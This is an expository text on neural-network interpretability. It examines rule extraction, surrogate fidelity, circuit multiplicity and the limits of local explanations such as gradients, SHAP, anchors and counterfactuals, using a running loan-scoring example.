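*Fidelity* is the share of inputs in a stated set for which the surrogate's output matches the model's. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the true answers. On heart-disease records held back for testing, TREPAN's trees agreed with the network for 94.1 per cent of patients but classified 81.8 per cent correctly.

A fidelity figure means little without a baseline. If the lender's network approves 90 of every 100 applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90 per cent. An average can also hide rules that match the network poorly, so *ReasonX* (2026) estimates fidelity separately for each endpoint of the tree. A loan officer could then see whether the rule for a particular applicant almost always matches the network or is little better than a guess.

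*Coverage* is the share of inputs for which some rule determines the output. The rule "refuse if debt exceeds 60 per cent of income" might hold without exception but cover only one applicant in 20. Adding a final rule such as "refuse everyone else" brings coverage to 100 per cent but usually lowers fidelity. *Size*, the number of rules or conditions, is a rough measure of how easily a person can follow the rules.

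### An exact tree for every network

The neurons in the lender's network are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which are active only when their total is positive. For any given set of active neurons, the network just multiplies and adds, so its output is a single weighted sum of income, debt and years. The network therefore splits the space of applicants into regions, each with its own linear formula.

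A tree can reproduce this exactly. It could first compare 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.30 × years with 1, since the neuron from the earlier example is active only when the sum is greater. After one such comparison for each of the 200 hidden neurons, the tree reaches the formula for the applicant's region. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without loops has an exact tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure for building one from the weights of networks like the lender's.

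The difficulty is the size of the tree. The 100 neurons in the first layer can cut the space of three inputs into as many as 166,751 regions, and the second layer can cut each region into as many again, for a total of up to about 28 billion. A trained network would probably have far fewer. For a related type of network, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M endpoints.

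Even a single path would be useless to an applicant, because it consists of up to 200 weighted sums. The exact tree follows the network's computation neuron by neuron, with perfect fidelity and full coverage. But it only restates the parameters in another form, so although every ReLU network has an exact set of rules, those rules don't make the network less opaque.

### How the vocabulary changes the number of rules

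The number of rules also depends on what a condition may contain. For example, a model might take two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and output "yes" whenever x is greater than y. One rule describes this boundary exactly if a condition may compare the two inputs, but if each condition can only compare one input with a fixed number, the diagonal boundary becomes a staircase. A staircase of n equal steps whose corners touch the diagonal misclassifies n triangles, each of area 1/(2n²). Together they cover 1/(2n) of the square, so an error of 1 per cent takes 50 steps and an error of 0.1 per cent takes 500. Centring the steps on the diagonal halves these numbers, but cutting the error to a tenth still takes ten times as many steps.

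A long list of rules may therefore reflect a poor vocabulary rather than a complicated model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice. Decision trees that test one input at each split could not closely imitate networks with more than two or three hidden layers, even near a single input.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, measured how much one additional concept can help decision trees. They trained models to predict from the coefficients of a degree-five polynomial whether it has one, three or five real roots. Neural networks reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, averaged over the three classes, and decision trees 59.9 per cent. The researchers then counted how often each polynomial's value changed sign between successive turning points, where it switches between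 rising and falling. With this count as an extra input, the trees reached 84.2 per cent.

The rule predicts one real root if there is no sign change, three if there is one, and five if there are more. It is not exact, because the count misses roots beyond the outermost turning points. Including the polynomial's sign at both far ends would give the exact number.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also trained a network on 63 engineered quantities, including this count, and extracted a tree with a fidelity of 98.9 per cent. This fidelity is less impressive because they had given the network the key concept. The result does not explain how the networks that received only the coefficients did almost as well.

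### Checking a rule on every input

A fidelity score comes from a sample, so it can't establish that a rule holds without exception. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for every possible input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but every known method that always finds one or shows that none exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable.

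The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of requirements such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every requirement holds. Wurm constructs a network whose output can reach 1 if the puzzle has a solution and otherwise always stays below 1. A fast way to check the rule "the output is below 1" would therefore also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

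This result concerns the hardest cases. The lender's network has only three inputs, so a program might be able to check a rule in all the network's regions. Similar limits apply to surrogates for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that every such ensemble has a single tree that reproduces it exactly, but that deciding whether a given tree does so is NP-hard.

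Wurm also proved that no finite set of ordinary rules can completely determine the scores of a ReLU network, unless the network gives every input the same score. The conclusion of an ordinary rule restricts only the output. It can place a score between 0.5 and 0.6, but it can't express how the score rises gradually with income. The exact tree avoids this limit because its endpoints contain formulas that use the inputs. The limit doesn't affect the lender's final decisions, since finitely many rules can separate approvals from refusals.

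### Short rules for medical networks

Researchers usually accept some errors in exchange for rules that people can read. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used a method modelled on biological evolution. Their program kept 100 rule sets, combined and randomly altered those that best matched a network's outputs, and repeated this for 200 generations. A condition could compare two measurements with each other, so a single condition would be enough to describe the diagonal boundary. In some runs, the program also favoured rule sets with fewer conditions.

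The networks had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and classified patients in three medical datasets. The table shows accuracy for patients without extreme measurements, from the runs with the narrowest definition of this group.

| Dataset | Network | Rules selected for matching the network | Rules also selected for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% (39 conditions) | 94.7% (1.5 conditions) |
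| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% (132 conditions) | 89.3% (7 conditions) |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% (103 conditions) | 72.4% (5.8 conditions) |

Rule sets with so few conditions are easy to read, and they classify patients nearly as well as the networks, but these figures measure agreement with the recorded diagnoses rather than with the networks. The breast cancer network was right about every patient, so the rules agreed with it as often as they agreed with the diagnoses, giving a fidelity of 94.7 per cent. For diabetes, the network and the longer rules were each wrong about roughly a quarter of the patients. Their fidelity could be anywhere from 47 per cent, if they were wrong about different patients, to 97 per cent, if they were mostly wrong about the same ones.

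The difference matters most where the rules do better than the network. For breast cancer patients with extreme measurements, the longer rules were right in 90.9 per cent of cases and the network in 75.9 per cent. That is a good reason to use the rules for diagnosis, but they must have disagreed with the network on at least 15 per cent of these patients, so they explain it poorly.

Fidelity also depends on which cases the researcher submits to the network. Kodavanti and colleagues repeated the experiment as if the original records had been lost, using random values for each measurement instead. Accuracy on real heart-disease patients fell from 90.0 to 83.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that the rules reproduced the network's mistakes in areas where it had little training data. Random values also produce combinations that no real patient has. When a small rule set has to match the network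 on those combinations, it has fewer conditions left for real patients.

When several of NeuroRule's rules apply to a patient, each adds points to the class it supports, and the method assigns the patient to the class with the most points. A reader can work out the result with seven conditions, but this gets harder with 132, when the sum begins to resemble the totals in Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuits.

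### Trees for individual neurons

Researchers can also fit rules to the parts of a network. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, did this for the board-game network that seems to rely on many local heuristics. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the contents of the 64 squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through a tree had at most four comparisons, so it could express a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine".

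In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an R² above 0.7, meaning they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Results also depend on which concepts researchers look for. Earlier researchers who used simple classifiers to look for black and white discs in OthelloGPT's internal values had accuracy below 80 per cent. When others looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose above 99 per cent.

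Singh and colleagues then replaced the neurons that had passed the threshold with the outputs of their trees. OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply.

In a more specific test, the team chose two patterns that can each make a given square a legal move, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then disabled the neurons whose trees responded to one of the patterns. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its value in 34.4 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern, but in only 7.9 per cent of positions with the other pattern. The trees therefore predict fairly well which moves a neuron affects. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the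 positions with the targeted pattern, so other parts of the network must also support it.

The remaining 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may follow rules that these trees can't express. A neuron might require five conditions at once, or respond to a quantity that varies continuously. Other neurons may take part in computations that we can only understand by considering many neurons or attention heads together. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to the next, and they don't regard these circuits as rule-based.

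Describing even part of a language model can take many rules. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They split the output of each attention head into separate signals and looked for word patterns that activate them. To illustrate, they give a rule that promotes "English" when the text contains a Canadian city and then "speaks", with an exception that suppresses it for Montreal. Most signals could be described well with about 100 rules each, but signals in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well.

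The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish texts that activated a signal most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. The researchers sampled just 100 signals from each of the model's 144 heads, and at 100 rules per signal, that sample alone would take 1.4 million rules.

### Imitation and mechanism

Sheh and Monteath use the term "post hoc rationalisation" for an explanation that fits a model's decisions but does not come from the process that produced them. They argue that infinitely many explanations may fit any finite set of decisions, but that only one matches that process.

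*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can reach similar results by very different processes. It compares models that receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. Two of these, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, averaged 85.4 and 86.4 per cent accuracy on 49 datasets. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among a few labelled rows that resemble the row being predicted, whereas TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the labelled rows of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to that row.

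The researchers required a surrogate not only to produce similar outputs but also to hold up in an experiment that kept only the components named in the rule. In a separate test, they made TabPFNv2 attend equally to all rows in the layer where the vote seems to take place, and its accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Applying the averaging rule to TabPFNv2's internal values lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, and applying the voting rule to those of TabICLv2 lowered it by 40. Biloš and colleagues present their rules as descriptions of behaviour, not of the internal computation, but their experiments rule out many surrogates that would score well on fidelity.

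### Several explanations for one network

If only one explanation matches the mechanism, thorough experiments should eventually single it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A person could describe XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". Both descriptions always give the same output, but they use different intermediate steps.

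The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these 85 fitted about 536 different combinations of logical steps. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and most of them are incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for XOR and searching for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To pass, a procedure had to predict correctly how the output would change when the researchers altered those neurons. Both procedures passed, in a total of 159 different arrangements. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced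 the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations.

Part of the problem is that running a circuit alone is a weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a model in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. When A is set to zero in the full model, the output can still be 1 because B also copies the input. This couldn't happen if only A mattered, and the same reasoning applies to B. Testing one component at a time therefore rules out both small circuits and leaves the one that contains A and B.

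The XOR results show that interventions do not always identify a single explanation, and several groups have since found the same ambiguity in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect it. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some with little overlap will produce almost the same totals, and if the leading answer is far enough ahead, they will all produce that answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports multiple circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The same study found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about which neurons mattered than replacing their values with ones from other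 inputs.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a detailed description of a circuit and a more abstract one can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues consider whether incompatible explanations might also be acceptable, as long as they predict what a network does and help people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

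The comparison with physics holds only if the competing explanations of a network also make the same predictions. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits made different predictions and were not functionally interchangeable. If the same were true of the lender's network, an engineer correcting it would need to know which circuit to change, even if every candidate had reproduced all the decisions in the test.

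## Why consistency under small changes is not an explanation

People who can't read a model often test it by changing an input slightly and watching the output. A loan officer adds $100 to an applicant's income, sees the network's score rise a little, then removes the $100 and sees the score fall back. After a few such trials, the network seems to follow a rule about income. The reasoning behind this impression has four steps:

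1. Small changes to an input change the output little, or in a steady direction.
2. A model that followed a rule would behave this way.
3. Therefore the model follows a rule.
4. The trend near an applicant reveals what the rule is.

Step 1 describes *local consistency*. Lipschitz continuity is a strict version of it, in which the output can change no faster than a fixed limit L. Every ReLU network satisfies this condition for some L, because each step of its arithmetic does. The lender's network satisfied it even before training, when its scores were useless. The officer's trials could have shown the same consistency then, so they are not evidence that training has produced a rule.

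Step 2 fails for some of the clearest rules. Under the lender's written policy, an applicant with an income of 50 and two years at the same address gets a loan if their debt is 19.9 but not if it is 20.1. Even if every rule produced gradual changes, step 3 would not follow, because something other than a rule might also produce them.

### A table of random scores

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a table. For every $1,000 of income from $0 to $200,000, a clerk draws a whole number from 0 to 100 at random and enters it as the score. For incomes in between, a program joins the neighbouring entries with a straight line. Part of the table might look like this:

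| Income | Score |
|---|---|
| $49,000 | 84 |
| $50,000 | 62 |
| $51,000 | 7 |
| $52,000 | 55 |
| $53,000 | 48 |

Neighbouring entries are $1,000 apart and differ by at most 100 points, so a $10 change in income moves the score by no more than 1 point, and by about a third of a point on average.

An applicant with an income of $50,400 scores 40. An officer who tries a few nearby incomes will find that each extra $10 lowers the score by 0.55 points. The officer might conclude that the lender penalises higher incomes. But the same trend would predict a score of −48 at $52,000, where the table has 55. In a list of random numbers like this one, the trend reverses at about two thirds of the entries.

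No principle links the scores. Writing down all 201 takes about 1,340 bits, and almost no table of this kind has a noticeably shorter description, by the same counting argument as for the functions of 20 questions. Anyone with the table can look up a score, so the program is not opaque in the strict sense. But someone who knows only the trend near one applicant can learn at most two of the 201 entries from it and has no basis for guessing the others. A similar table for three inputs, with 201 values each, would have more than 8 million entries, and its scores could change just as gradually.

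### Two features with no average effect

Trends can also fail to reveal a rule that exists. Suppose a program scores applicants on whether they own their home and whether they are self-employed. It gives 80 points if exactly one is true and 20 points otherwise, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR) again.

| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 80 | 20 |
| Self-employed | 20 | 80 |

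If the four groups are equally large, homeowners score 50 on average, and so do renters. Employees and self-employed applicants also average 50. Neither feature appears to have any effect in these averages, yet changing either one moves any applicant's score by 60 points.

The same thing can happen when scores change gradually. Let x be the share of a home that the applicant has paid off and y the share of income from self-employment, both from 0 to 1, and let the score be

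20 + 60 × (x + y − 2xy)

This formula agrees with the table at its four corners, and a change of 0.01 in either input moves the score by at most 0.6 points. Each extra 0.01 of x adds 0.6 points for an employee (y = 0), subtracts 0.6 points for someone with only self-employment income (y = 1), and has no effect for someone halfway between (y = 0.5). An officer would not find this one-line formula by studying one applicant's trend or the average trend over all applicants.

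### Four kinds of local explanation

The officer's trials roughly measure the *gradient*, a list of slopes that show how fast the score changes when each input alone changes slightly. Researchers have developed several other local explanations that work for almost any model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. In its most common version, the calculation starts from the average score over all applicants. It then fixes the features one at a time at the applicant's values, lets the others vary as they do among applicants in general, and records how much the average moves at each step. The result depends on the order of the features, so SHAP averages over all orders. With d features, the value of feature j is

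Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of other features, |J| is the number of features in J, and v(J) is the average score with the features in J fixed. The values for all features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

In the XOR table, an employee who owns a home scores 80, which is 30 above the average. Fixing home ownership first leaves the average at 50, and fixing employment then raises it to 80, so this order credits employment with all 30 points. The other order credits home ownership with all 30. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature 15 points. A different program could start from 50, add 15 for owning a home or subtract 15 for renting, and add 15 for being an employee or subtract 15 for self-employment. This applicant would have the same score and SHAP values under both programs.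 But if the applicant sold the home and started renting, the score would drop to 50 under the additive program and to 20 under XOR.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explaining a decision by a condition, called an anchor, that almost guarantees it. An anchor's *precision* is the share of inputs meeting the condition that receive the same decision as the input being explained, and its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that meet the condition. Their program starts with an empty condition and keeps adding the clause that gives the highest estimated precision, until it can establish with high statistical confidence that the precision has reached a chosen threshold, which they set at 95 per cent. For a model that predicts whether loans will turn out badly, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

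A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. Ideally the change is the smallest one that works, although Wachter and colleagues think that several different changes may be more useful to an applicant. They present these explanations as facts about how the decision depends on the applicant's circumstances, and do not try to describe the model's internal logic.

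The four methods might produce the following reports for the applicant whom the lender's network scored at 0.54. Income and debt are in thousands of dollars.

| Method | Report |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The score changes by 0.004 per unit of income, −0.012 per unit of debt and 0.020 per year at the address |
| SHAP | The average score is 0.60; income adds 0.03, debt subtracts 0.05 and years at the address subtract 0.04 |
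| Anchor | With an income of at least 45 and a debt of at most 16, the network approves 95 per cent of applicants (precision); 12 per cent of applicants meet this condition (coverage) |
| Counterfactual | With a debt of 19 instead of 15, the network would refuse the loan |

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

All four reports can be correct and still reveal little about the network's other decisions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues give a mathematical test of whether they reveal anything. The test starts from what the recipient already knows, in the form of a class F of functions that the model might compute. The recipient sees the score f(x₀) for an applicant x₀ and can discard every function that gives this applicant a different score. The explanation then eliminates the functions for which it would be false.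 This leaves two sets:

F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all functions g in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it eliminates at least one function from F_predict. To be *informative*, it must also limit what the model could do with other inputs. Imagine drawing 50 other applicants at random. Each function in F_predict gives them a list of 50 scores. The explanation is informative for samples of this size if there is some chance of drawing 50 applicants for whom it rules out a list:

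Pr(some list from F_predict matches no function in F_explain) > 0

An explanation is uninformative if, for almost every sample, it rules out none of the lists that were possible before it. A method is *fully uninformative* for a class of functions if its explanations are uninformative for every finite sample size, every function in the class and almost every input.

Decision trees with at most three comparisons on each path show that an explanation can be non-trivial without being informative. A tree's score is constant except at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero for almost every applicant. A reported gradient of zero rules out trees with a threshold exactly at this applicant's income. But moving such a threshold slightly produces a tree that fits the report and leaves the other 50 applicants' scores unchanged.

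How much someone learns from a gradient also depends on what they already know. If they know that the function is linear and have seen one score, the gradient lets them determine the function completely. Someone who already knows the slopes too learns nothing from it.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for all its inputs only if the model is already simple. They prove a version of this for tabular data, as in the following table, where the depth of a tree is the largest number of comparisons on any path.

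| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per input | Trees with a limit on depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100 per cent | Trees of any depth | Trees with a limit on depth |
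| Anchor with precision of 100 per cent | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees with a limit on depth; functions with a limit on their slope, if the report includes the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

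### Slopes that can change quickly

The proof for gradients uses the gaps between applicants. Some small region around x₀ always contains none of the 50 others. One can change any function in F_predict inside this region to give it the reported slope at x₀, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. The new function fits the explanation and gives the 50 applicants the same scores as the old one.

A limit on the slope does not prevent this, because one can add a ripple that is as low as necessary and narrow enough to be just as steep. This limit is the Lipschitz condition, so the theorem applies directly to step 4 of the officer's reasoning. A recipient who knows only that a model is locally consistent cannot conclude anything with certainty from its gradient about how it scores a random sample of other applicants.

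The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(10,000x) shows how far a slope can stray from the general trend. Let x be an applicant's income on a scale where 1 stands for $200,000. The sine lies between −1 and 1, so the score always stays within 0.01 of x. But the slope is

f′(x) = 1 + 100 cos(10,000x)

and runs from −99 to 101. Two applicants whose incomes differ by only $63 can have these two extreme slopes. An applicant with a slope of 101 might expect a raise of $1,000, or 0.005 on this scale, to add about 0.5 to the score. In fact it changes the score by an amount between −0.015 and 0.025. For almost half of all incomes the slope is negative, even though richer applicants generally score higher.

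This model does have a good readable rule: the score equals x to within 0.01. The officer could find it by comparing incomes further apart, since the average slope over a difference of $20,000 is always between 0.8 and 1.2. The gradient fails because it measures the model over such small changes that the ripple dominates.

Günther and colleagues prove the general version of this example. Gradients are informative for linear functions but fully uninformative for functions that may depart from a straight line by any fixed amount, however small.

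A gradient is informative if the slope can change only gradually, because the reported slope then limits what scores nearby applicants can have. The lender's network does not meet this condition, because the slope of a ReLU network can jump when a neuron switches on or off. But the lender could also report a distance and a limit on how fast the slope changes within that distance. The gradient would then be informative even if the recipient otherwise knew only that the model's slope is bounded and continuous. Such a report concerns the stability of the explanation, which is separate from the stability of the score. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola formalised this kind of stability as Lipschitz continuity.

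### Trees with room for exceptions

SHAP uses more of the model than the gradient does, but it can miss exceptions too. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of $50,000. If all features vary continuously, 50 other random applicants will almost certainly share none of the first applicant's values. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the 50 in a tiny box and give that box any score. The first applicant's SHAP values stay the same if the tree keeps the original scores for all inputs that share a value with that applicant and uses one more box to restore the average.

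The result also holds for models that add up separate trees, one for each feature. SHAP should do best on these models, because its value for each feature is exactly what that feature's tree contributes, relative to the tree's average. But knowing what an income of $50,000 contributes is not enough to work out what an income of $51,000 contributes.

The proof requires inputs that vary continuously. It does not cover the lender's data as recorded, because applicants give their years at an address in whole numbers and often share a value. The XOR example shows that SHAP can be ambiguous with yes/no inputs too, but one example is much weaker than a theorem about every function in a class.

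SHAP values can also depend on a model's scores for inputs that never occur. Suppose two inputs are always equal, so all applicants lie on the diagonal of a square. SHAP combines one applicant's first input with another's second, and most of these combinations lie off the diagonal. Changing the model's scores there can produce the reported SHAP values without changing any real applicant's score. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can therefore be uninformative in this case, even for functions that are constant within each cell of a known grid.

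A limit on depth removes this freedom. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K endpoints, and a large enough sample can use all of them. The sample then determines the tree's score over most of the input space and constrains its average score. The applicant's score and SHAP values also determine the average, so some lists of scores are no longer possible. The proof requires a sample at least about as large as the number of endpoints, which is 8 for a depth of 3 and more than a million for a depth of 20. For a tree that deep, the theorem guarantees little that an applicant could use.

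### Anchors with and without exceptions

An anchor with a precision of 95 per cent is compatible with every possible list of decisions for the applicants in the sample. It seems to offer more than a slope because it states a condition and a decision, but the model can still decide differently for 5 per cent of the inputs that meet the condition. A deep tree can put some of these exceptions in tiny boxes around the applicants in the sample whose decisions conflict with the anchor, and spread the rest among other inputs that meet the condition.

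If a condition has a precision of 100 per cent, everyone who meets it receives the same decision. The condition is then a full rule, although only for the inputs it covers. The threshold used by Ribeiro and colleagues allows exceptions.

However, calling a 95 per cent anchor uninformative is harsh. At that precision, the model could refuse ten random applicants who all meet the anchor's condition, but the probability of this is about 1 in 10 trillion, so an officer would be right to expect most of them to get the loan. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's decisions on new cases more accurately than linear explanations or no explanation did. Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it lets the recipient exclude something with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave the extension to high probabilities for future work.

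### One point with a different decision

A counterfactual that is not guaranteed to be the closest one reveals the decision at only one additional point. Continuous functions and deep trees can take any values at the 50 sampled applicants and still give the required decision at that point, so the counterfactual is uninformative. An applicant who matches the counterfactual exactly can still rely on it, but one who reduces a debt and also changes jobs in the meantime ends up at a different point, where the counterfactual guarantees nothing.

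If the counterfactual is the closest possible one, every input nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. This excludes many functions in any of the classes. But the methods in use search for a nearby point and cannot guarantee that none is closer. Changing one input at a time, as in the £45,000 income example, does not solve the problem either, because even the smallest such change only determines decisions along lines through the applicant's position, where a random sample from a continuous population almost never falls.

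Local consistency helps here. Suppose the lender's score can change by at most 0.02 per $1,000 of debt, and the counterfactual with a debt of $19,000 has a score of 0.46. The score then stays below 0.5 for any debt less than $2,000 away from $19,000, if income and years at the address stay the same. Applicants need both the limit and the score to work this out, and they rarely receive either.

Günther and colleagues prove that the methods remain fully uninformative for the same classes given any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors do not overlap. Each explanation constrains the model only in places that a sufficiently flexible function can adjust separately. As with a single explanation, this result concerns certainty, so a thousand consistent explanations may still make some models much more plausible than others.

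### Informative about a neighbourhood

A local explanation can be informative even when no rule lies behind the scores, as with the random table. If the recipient knows that the scores follow a straight line between whole thousands of dollars, the score of 40 and the slope of −55 points per $1,000 determine every score from $50,000 to $51,000. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions that, like this one, are linear within each cell of a known grid. So the positive theorems, which show that sufficient smoothness makes a local explanation informative, do not show that the officer is right.

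The applicant with an income of $50,400 could use the explanation to predict the exact effect of a $200 raise. It would not help with a $2,000 raise, and it would not explain why the score is 62 at $50,000 and 7 at $51,000, since the only reason is the clerk's random draw. The definition requires only that an explanation exclude some behaviour somewhere, even if only in a tiny neighbourhood, which is far less than recovering a rule. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for a good explanation, but explicitly not a sufficient one.

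### Whether real models are simple enough

A defender of local explanations can reply that nobody deploys the models in these proofs. The negative theorems rely on functions that can fit any finite set of scores. A network with 10,601 parameters can't do that for an unlimited number of applicants, so the theorems don't strictly apply when the network's size is known. Mingard and colleagues also found a bias toward simple functions in small networks, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes theory and experiments suggesting that a network's chance of computing a function falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex.

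This is a reasonable argument against assuming the worst, but the recipient needs a limit on this particular model's complexity, which a general tendency does not provide. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the choice of activation function (ReLU in the lender's network) can strengthen or weaken the preference for simplicity, and links that preference to networks that learn shortcuts. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts an argument that the preference of ReLU networks suits image classification but not tabular data, which lenders use. It also finds no proof that simplicity in an individual model leads to good results on new data. A network's accuracy on new applicants therefore does not establish that the network is simple.

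"Simple" can also mean different things. The preference in these studies is largely for functions with short descriptions, whereas gradients are informative when slopes change slowly. The function x + 0.01 sin(10,000x) fits in a few characters, but its slopes are almost useless. The random table has no short description, though its slope stays constant for $1,000 at a time.

A simple explanation may also exist but be hard to find. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on random variations of one input. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from similar queries. According to *The Query Channel*, neither method can reliably recover an explanation that requires more information than the queries can supply, even if the explanation is correct and simple.

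### Tests on trained networks

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use feature attribution methods to answer a specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. It proves a theorem about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the values it assigns to all features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input to the input in question.

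Suppose somebody uses the reported value for income to decide between "the score rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". The test's *sensitivity* is the worst probability of a correct answer for any model in which the score falls, and its *specificity* is the same for any model in which it rises. For sufficiently flexible models, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

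A coin toss also reaches 1. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away, so that the reported value for income can be set to any number. SHAP can therefore give the same value to models with opposite trends. The theorem still holds if every model satisfies a Lipschitz condition, so local consistency does not help SHAP here.

Suppose both inputs to the smooth XOR score are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant has paid off half a home and is fully self-employed. The score is 50, and SHAP gives both features a value of zero. Yet if the applicant pays off another tenth of the home, the score drops by 6 points. This example undermines the kind of conclusion researchers drew in a study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues. They took SHAP values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients'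 survival.

This theorem and the negative results of Günther and colleagues concern the worst case, but two other results do not. Bilodeau and colleagues considered single-input models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild assumptions about the baseline, complete and linear methods gave the wrong sign for the slope in between a quarter and half of these models.

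They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, three of images and five of tables, including one of credit applications. For 20 test cases per network, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10 per cent of their range and checked whether higher values gave higher outputs than lower ones. They then tested whether several explanation methods could predict the answer, and whether the methods could predict if the model was sensitive to a feature. Across both questions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Ordinary gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On the images, no method did much better than chance.

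These experiments partly support the reply that real models are simpler than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that gradients did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. But this simplicity did not make SHAP reliable for these questions, and gradients also failed in many cases. They write that, without detailed knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work for a given task.

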